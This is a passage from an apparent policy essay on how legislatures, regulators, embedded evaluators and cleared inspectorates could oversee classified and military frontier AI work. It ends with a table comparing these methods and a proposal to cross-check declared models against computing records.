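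Evaluators sometimes see models that the public does not know about. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR relied on each company to identify its most capable model. Transluce will also test at least one internal-only model, but if it finds something alarming, it can tell the board committee but not the public.

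### Whether these evaluators may see classified work

None of these agreements can entitle an evaluator to see classified work, because a company cannot grant that right. A former official on METR's staff might still hold a clearance, but working at Anthropic would not by itself give them an officially recognised need to know. "Employee-like" access therefore means, at most, the access of an employee without a clearance. Transluce's published terms and Mascellino's account of the accord do not mention classified work.

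Anthropic cannot itself watch how the military uses Claude Gov, so in some cases it would have little to show an inspector. If the company agreed and its contract allowed it, an evaluator could lawfully examine an unclassified government version before delivery to see how far its refusals differ from the public version's.

On-site evaluators would make it harder for a developer to exaggerate how much of its work is classified, because they could notice an allegedly classified model running on an ordinary internal system. But the developer could then move the model out of their scope. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at its discretion. Such evaluators would constrain an agency even less, since it can put its project on a classified network and forbid the company to mention it.

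Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. People who share an office for years tend to give each other the benefit of the doubt. This does not make METR's findings wrong, and its criticism of Anthropic's August report suggests some independence. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods, and rotating staff between companies would also help. Money is another source of pressure. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, while Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent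 evaluation.

A dispute in Britain shows that a voluntary evaluator cannot replace an overseer with legal powers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December because the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Its head of UK operations conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is reasonable, because competitors would learn nothing from the report if the committee kept it private. The dispute does not seem to have involved classified information, so a committee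 asking about a defence project could expect an even firmer refusal.

### A civilian inspectorate with clearances

A permanent inspectorate could combine a regulator's legal powers with an evaluator's place inside the company. The legislature would create and fund it, and give its staff the right to enter any frontier developer's premises, including areas set aside for classified work. Inspectors would see the models, test results and computing records, but would not usually need the names of intelligence targets or operational plans. If every model they examined passed certain tests, they could publish that finding without describing the models.

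The law would also have to specify who decides what inspectors need to know, since clearances would be of little use if each agency decided this project by project. To avoid the disputes over scope that troubled the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the law could define "model" to include tuned versions and give inspectors a quick way to take disagreements to a judge or a congressional committee.

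Britain's AI Security Institute has some features of such a body. It is part of a government department, so its staff can hold British clearances and work with the intelligence services, which a private evaluator cannot arrange. But it has relied on agreements with developers rather than a legal power to demand models, and White's letter calls Anthropic's relationship with the British government a "partnership". Because the institute sits inside government and answers to ministers, it is more useful against a company that hides a model than against a ministry that does. What it learns does not automatically reach a parliamentary committee like Byrne's. A British clearance also gives no right to American secrets. If a US agency had a developer adapt a model in California, the institute would hear about it only if the Americans chose to share the information.

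The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes a more modest change to the testing programme under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Under its proposal, the Pentagon would designate federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. It suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, among others. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon, and they do not depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, would publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners".

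The proposal would cost little to try and would provide a second opinion on classified tests from people who can read them. Developers would struggle to mislead these assessors about a model they had submitted. But the centres depend for their income on government sponsors, above all the Pentagon, so they are badly placed to expose a project that the Pentagon wants hidden. They would also assess only the models sent to them. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would still be an improvement, because outsiders could then object if an organisation with no plausible defensive role received early access.

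Inspectors can cause delay, and an army may not be able to wait months for a report. The inspectorate could work while the agency tested the model, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days, after which the agency could proceed while the inspectors continued. Leaks are a more serious risk, because a resident inspector might see secrets from several rival companies as well as from an agency. Small teams that read sensitive material only on site would limit the damage any one person could do. But small teams would also be more likely to grow close to the people they inspect, so the inspectorate would have to move them regularly and would lose some expertise as a result.

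Inspectors would also need a way to warn the public. They could publish a bare statement that they had found a serious problem at a particular company and that an agency had not fixed it. The responsible minister or secretary would then have to publicly accept or reject their advice. The statement might still reveal that a secret project existed. If officials had a good reason to object, the inspectors could go to a legislative committee first and publish later.

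### Keeping dual-use models under civilian rules

Nearly every general-purpose model is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A law could presume that such a model, and every version made from it, stays under civilian rules no matter how widely the military uses it. To get an exemption, an agency would have to show the regulator or a judge that the model had no civilian counterpart and that the ordinary duties would cause specific harm. The agency could keep its use of the model secret either way. The overseer would still receive the model's documentation and test results, with a classified annex where necessary.

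The EU AI Act comes close to this for a public model that a ministry also uses. A presumption would also settle the disputed status of a model made only for the ministry, in favour of oversight. A developer could no longer use one defence contract to keep a commercial model out of oversight. An agency could still secretly train or tune a model on its own computers, but this would now be illegal, so its employees would have a much clearer reason to report it.

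Security officials could reasonably object that a tuned version may be more sensitive than anything else in the project, since its weights could reveal what the agency knows. They might also object that disputes over a model's status would delay its use. The law could let the agency use the model until the judge rules, as long as the agency has declared it first. People would disagree about when a heavily retrained model stops being a version of the old one. Counting all the computing that went into both, as the EU and California already do, would settle most of these cases.

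### The methods compared

No government seems to have tried most of these methods on classified AI work, so the table's ratings are judgements based on the procedures themselves and on nuclear and chemical inspections.

| Method | Who asks | What stays hidden | Developer that overstates its secret work | Agency that wants its project unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring existence | Regulator | Purpose and test results | Good, if an official confirms each entry | Weak |
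| Expiring certificate | Regulator | The reasons for secrecy | Very good | Weak |
| Public count | Legislature | Everything except totals | Fair | Very weak |
| Classified annex | Cleared overseer | Details, from the public | Good | Weak |
| Managed access | Inspector with a specific question | Whatever does not bear on the question | Very good | Fair, if inspectors may enter government areas |
| Embedded evaluator | Evaluator, by agreement | Classified work and redacted findings | Fair | Very weak |
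| Cleared inspectorate | Inspector, by law | Details, from the public | Very good | Fair to good |
| Civilian presumption | Regulator or judge | The model's use | Good | Fair |

Certificates would deal with most exaggeration by developers fairly easily and at little cost. Hidden agency projects are much harder to deal with because most inspection methods begin with someone in the agency admitting that there is something to inspect. An inspectorate would need at least one source of information that the agency did not control, perhaps records of computing use. If a developer's declared models accounted for 93 per cent of the hours its chips had run, a cleared inspector could ask about the remaining 7 per cent without having heard of any project.

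That check would catch a large training run but could easily miss a small adaptation of an existing model, which might go unnoticed among rounding errors and failed jobs. The inspectorate would therefore also need a secure channel for cleared engineers to report a model directly, without permission from the agency or the company. One engineer's report could give inspectors a serial number to look for, and under managed access the agency would then have to account for it.
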